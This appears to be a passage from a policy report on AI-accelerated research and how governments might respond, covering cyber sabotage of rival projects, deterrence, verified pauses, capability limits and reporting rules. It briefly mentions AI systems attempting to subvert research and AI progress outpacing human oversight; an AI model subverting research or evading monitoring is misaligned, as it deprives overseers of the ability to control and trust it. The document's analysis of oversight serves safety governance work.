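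A 23-fold advantage is about four and a half doublings of the hacking horizon. Suppose the horizon would double every 4.7 months without AI's help, and AI speeds up this doubling as much as it speeds up AI progress overall. At a multiplier of 1.5, a country would need a lead of more than 15 months to have that advantage. At 5 it would need just over five months, and at 25 about five weeks. The American lead over China is probably six to nine months. On these assumptions, that lead is too short for sabotage on this scale at a multiplier of 1.5 but long enough at 5.

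Defenders can reduce the damage. In the scenario, China moves its researchers to a single isolated site near its largest data centre, and both sides use AI to find and fix bugs. Dean tentatively expects defence to have the advantage as both sides improve through 2028. If so, sabotage could be most effective only briefly, which would give a government with a temporary advantage a reason to use it quickly.

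Past cyberattacks are another reason to treat the estimates with some caution. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that states have almost always used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes. Attackers struggled to predict the effects of an operation, work within complex secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to make broad and lasting attacks more feasible, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

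That shortage could ease even if AI research never sped up further, because GPT-6.2 Astra can already break into a hardened test network for $168. But the effects of an attack may remain hard to predict. A state that wants to delay a rival by a month cannot be sure that its attack will cause more than a day's delay, or that the damage will not spread to hospitals and power stations.

Governments are already using AI companies' expertise for cyberattacks. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to carry out offensive AI cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Nothing indicates that the targets were AI projects.

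### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build a vastly superior AI, its rivals are in danger whether or not it keeps control of the AI. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and the prospect of sabotage should deter any state from trying.

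The threat is a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin with espionage. It might then bribe insiders or use hackers to secretly degrade a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want large data centres to be far from cities.

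Moving the chips underground would not protect them much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. The project could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a tenfold speed-up could fit a decade of AI development into a year, and that the feedback loop might accelerate beyond human oversight. If software supplies three-quarters of AI progress, a tenfold speed-up overall requires a software progress multiplier of about 13. Deterrence has little purpose at a multiplier of 1.5, because no state would plausibly bomb a data centre to prevent a few extra months of progress. At higher multipliers, rivals have more to prevent, but they have to notice the speed-up and respond in time. If they take three months,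 the AI project will have made 15 months of human-pace software progress at a multiplier of 5, and more than six years' worth at 25.

A speed-up could be hard for rivals to notice. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to improve the next model. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed more than two months to estimate the speed-up. A spy agency might learn enough by reading researchers' messages, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Even a rival that noticed the speed-up would have no obvious point at which to act. If the multiplier rises gradually from 2 to 13, a rival might wait too long or attack a project that was never going to accelerate much.

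Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce this danger. An AI system inside a data centre could check the code and report only whether the project follows the agreed rules, so the inspecting state would not learn any secrets. They call the idea speculative, and states would have to build and test such a system before they could rely on it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that deterrence is one of the promising alternatives to a race, because both sides would slow down. But it argues that deterrence would probably only delay progress, and that it risks military escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept that the delay would be temporary, since they do not want the standoff to last indefinitely.

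The paper's other objection is more serious. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could enforce its threat only with missiles, which would be much more dangerous than having several milder options. Relying on sabotage also conflicts with the effort to bring laboratories to SL5, because foreign spies cannot monitor or quietly disrupt a laboratory they cannot enter. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this trade-off. They want companies to keep their models from terrorists and rogue insiders, but consider protection against a rival superpower implausible and likely to increase the risk of escalation.

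MAIM therefore seems more useful as a description of how frightened states might behave than as a plan. It gives governments a reason to talk before the multiplier gets very high, but it does not ensure that they will notice the acceleration in time or agree on what they saw.

### An agreement to slow down or pause

Anthropic's June 2026 essay argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) described this as a call for an industry-wide pause, but Anthropic's own commitment was conditional. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify.

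Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before it called for a pause. A leading company could benefit from a pause that kept its rivals behind it, so suspicion is reasonable. But the obstacles Anthropic described would exist whatever its motives.

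An agreed pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. States have verified arms agreements before, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust. A company could pause alone immediately, but that would mostly let another company take the lead.

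The reward for cheating also grows with the speed-up. At a multiplier of 1.5, a developer that secretly kept working during a three-month pause would gain four and a half months of software progress at the human pace. At a multiplier of 25, it would gain more than six years' worth, and inspectors would have to discover the violation within days. They would need to know what the developer's chips were doing as well as how many it had, because a software intelligence explosion could happen on existing chips.

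At a multiplier of 1.5, a pause is much easier to check but harder to justify, because governments would give up some of AI's benefits to avoid an acceleration that might never come. The best arrangement is probably to build the means of verification now and decide later whether to use them. Chan and colleagues cite *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, in support of verified agreements on the pace of AI and of countries working together to deter anyone who expands automated AI research. Such a plan could go unused if the speed-up stayed small, but if the multiplier reached 25 before inspectors were in place, 25 years of software progress at the human pace would happen during a year of negotiations.

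The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), made a counter-proposal: the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it freely. Howard does not want to slow AI down, but argues that a company worried about self-improving AI should do this. The rule would reduce the leader's advantage and needs no treaty. But contrary to what Howard says, it would not stop the frontier from advancing, because a follower could use the model to overtake the leader. It would also give everyone access to the best available model for hacking.

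### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, whatever the speed of research. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing, which OpenAI has found gets harder as models improve.

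*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. OpenAI said it wanted common rules because, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, it put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether its rivals were being equally careful.

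Suppose every developer had to stop for a three-month safety check each time AI made as much progress as it would in a year without AI's help. If software supplies three-quarters of that progress, the checks would have the following effect.

| Progress multiplier | Time for a year's worth of progress | Time including the check | Overall speed-up with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.7 months | 11.7 months | 1.02× |
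| 5 | 3 months | 6 months | 2× |
| 25 | 19 days | 3.6 months | 3.3× |

A capability limit could therefore control even a very large speed-up, if everyone respected it. At a multiplier of 25, the checks would cut overall progress from 19 times the unaided pace to just over three times. At 1.5, they would cancel almost all the benefit of using AI for research, so regulators might prefer lighter checks. The calculation also assumes that research stops during the checks. If a company only delayed training and kept improving its methods, the jump to its next model could be much larger.

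Followers outside the agreement would keep going. A leader seven months ahead could complete two of these checks before a follower on the same path caught up. The lead would last nearly two years at a multiplier of 1.5, a year at 5 and about seven months at 25. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. At high speeds, that body would have to exist before the first check began.

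The yardstick is a further problem. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If a model gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model has a lower perplexity.

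In his 4 December article on Anthropic's perplexity figures, Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Three Claude models predicted text almost equally well but differed in capability after reinforcement learning, which supports his first objection. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a model that is much better at research or hacking.

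Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Direct tests of hacking and research ability would be better triggers, with perplexity as one supporting measure. But at a multiplier of 25, evaluators could struggle to produce new tests fast enough.

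### Is it legal for competitors to agree to slow down?

An agreement between companies might break American competition law. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

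Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

If the speed-up is small, companies can wait for that guidance, and customers have a stronger argument that a slowdown would deprive them of better products for little gain in safety. If it is large, waiting is risky, because a company with a multiplier of 5 would make ten years of human-pace software progress during a two-year lawsuit. Legal uncertainty might also discourage a company from proposing a pause when it mattered most.

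A law that imposed the same limits on every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. But Congress can be slow too, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

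### Who would see the speed-up coming?

Each of these proposals depends on people outside the laboratories knowing how fast AI research is going. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report three kinds of information. The first is data on research spending and bottlenecks, which would help predict an intelligence explosion. The second is the share of research done by AI and the pace of efficiency gains, which would help detect one. The third is how companies oversee the AI systems that do research, which important decisions those systems influence, and any incidents.

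*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. It suggests that governments collect four of them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the division of compute between activities, and compute's share of research spending. A rising compute share may mean that AI is replacing people, but it may also mean that companies are doing bigger training runs or that chips cost more.

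These metrics mostly record automation that has already happened, and they may barely register the last stage. If people must do whatever AI cannot, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the metric by only nine points but makes research labour ten times as productive. Companies might also understate their automation to avoid regulation, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that independent organisations check the figures.

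Current law requires much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules, including those in New York and the European Union, either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what companies must measure. So a company could describe its safety procedures without revealing that its research had become five times as fast. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on the laws of California and New York and a bill in Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If the framework only copied the reporting rules in those measures, it would leave the same gap.

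Better figures will not help much unless someone has decided how to respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the proposed metrics lack thresholds for excessive automation, and that Anthropic publishes such figures without saying what values would trigger limits. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy does define a threshold for the overall pace, which is two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which is close to that threshold, although METR used a later period for comparison.

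Reports also have to be frequent enough. Quarterly reports would probably be enough at a multiplier of 1.5, but at a multiplier of 25, each would cover more than six years of human-pace software progress. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. These auditors or supervisors could raise the alarm without waiting for the next report.

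Even then, a confidential report to the US government would not reassure China. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that countries also share information about incidents, agree on norms for reporting early warning signs, and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Governments could start all three while the multiplier is still around 2, without first agreeing on whether it will ever reach 25.
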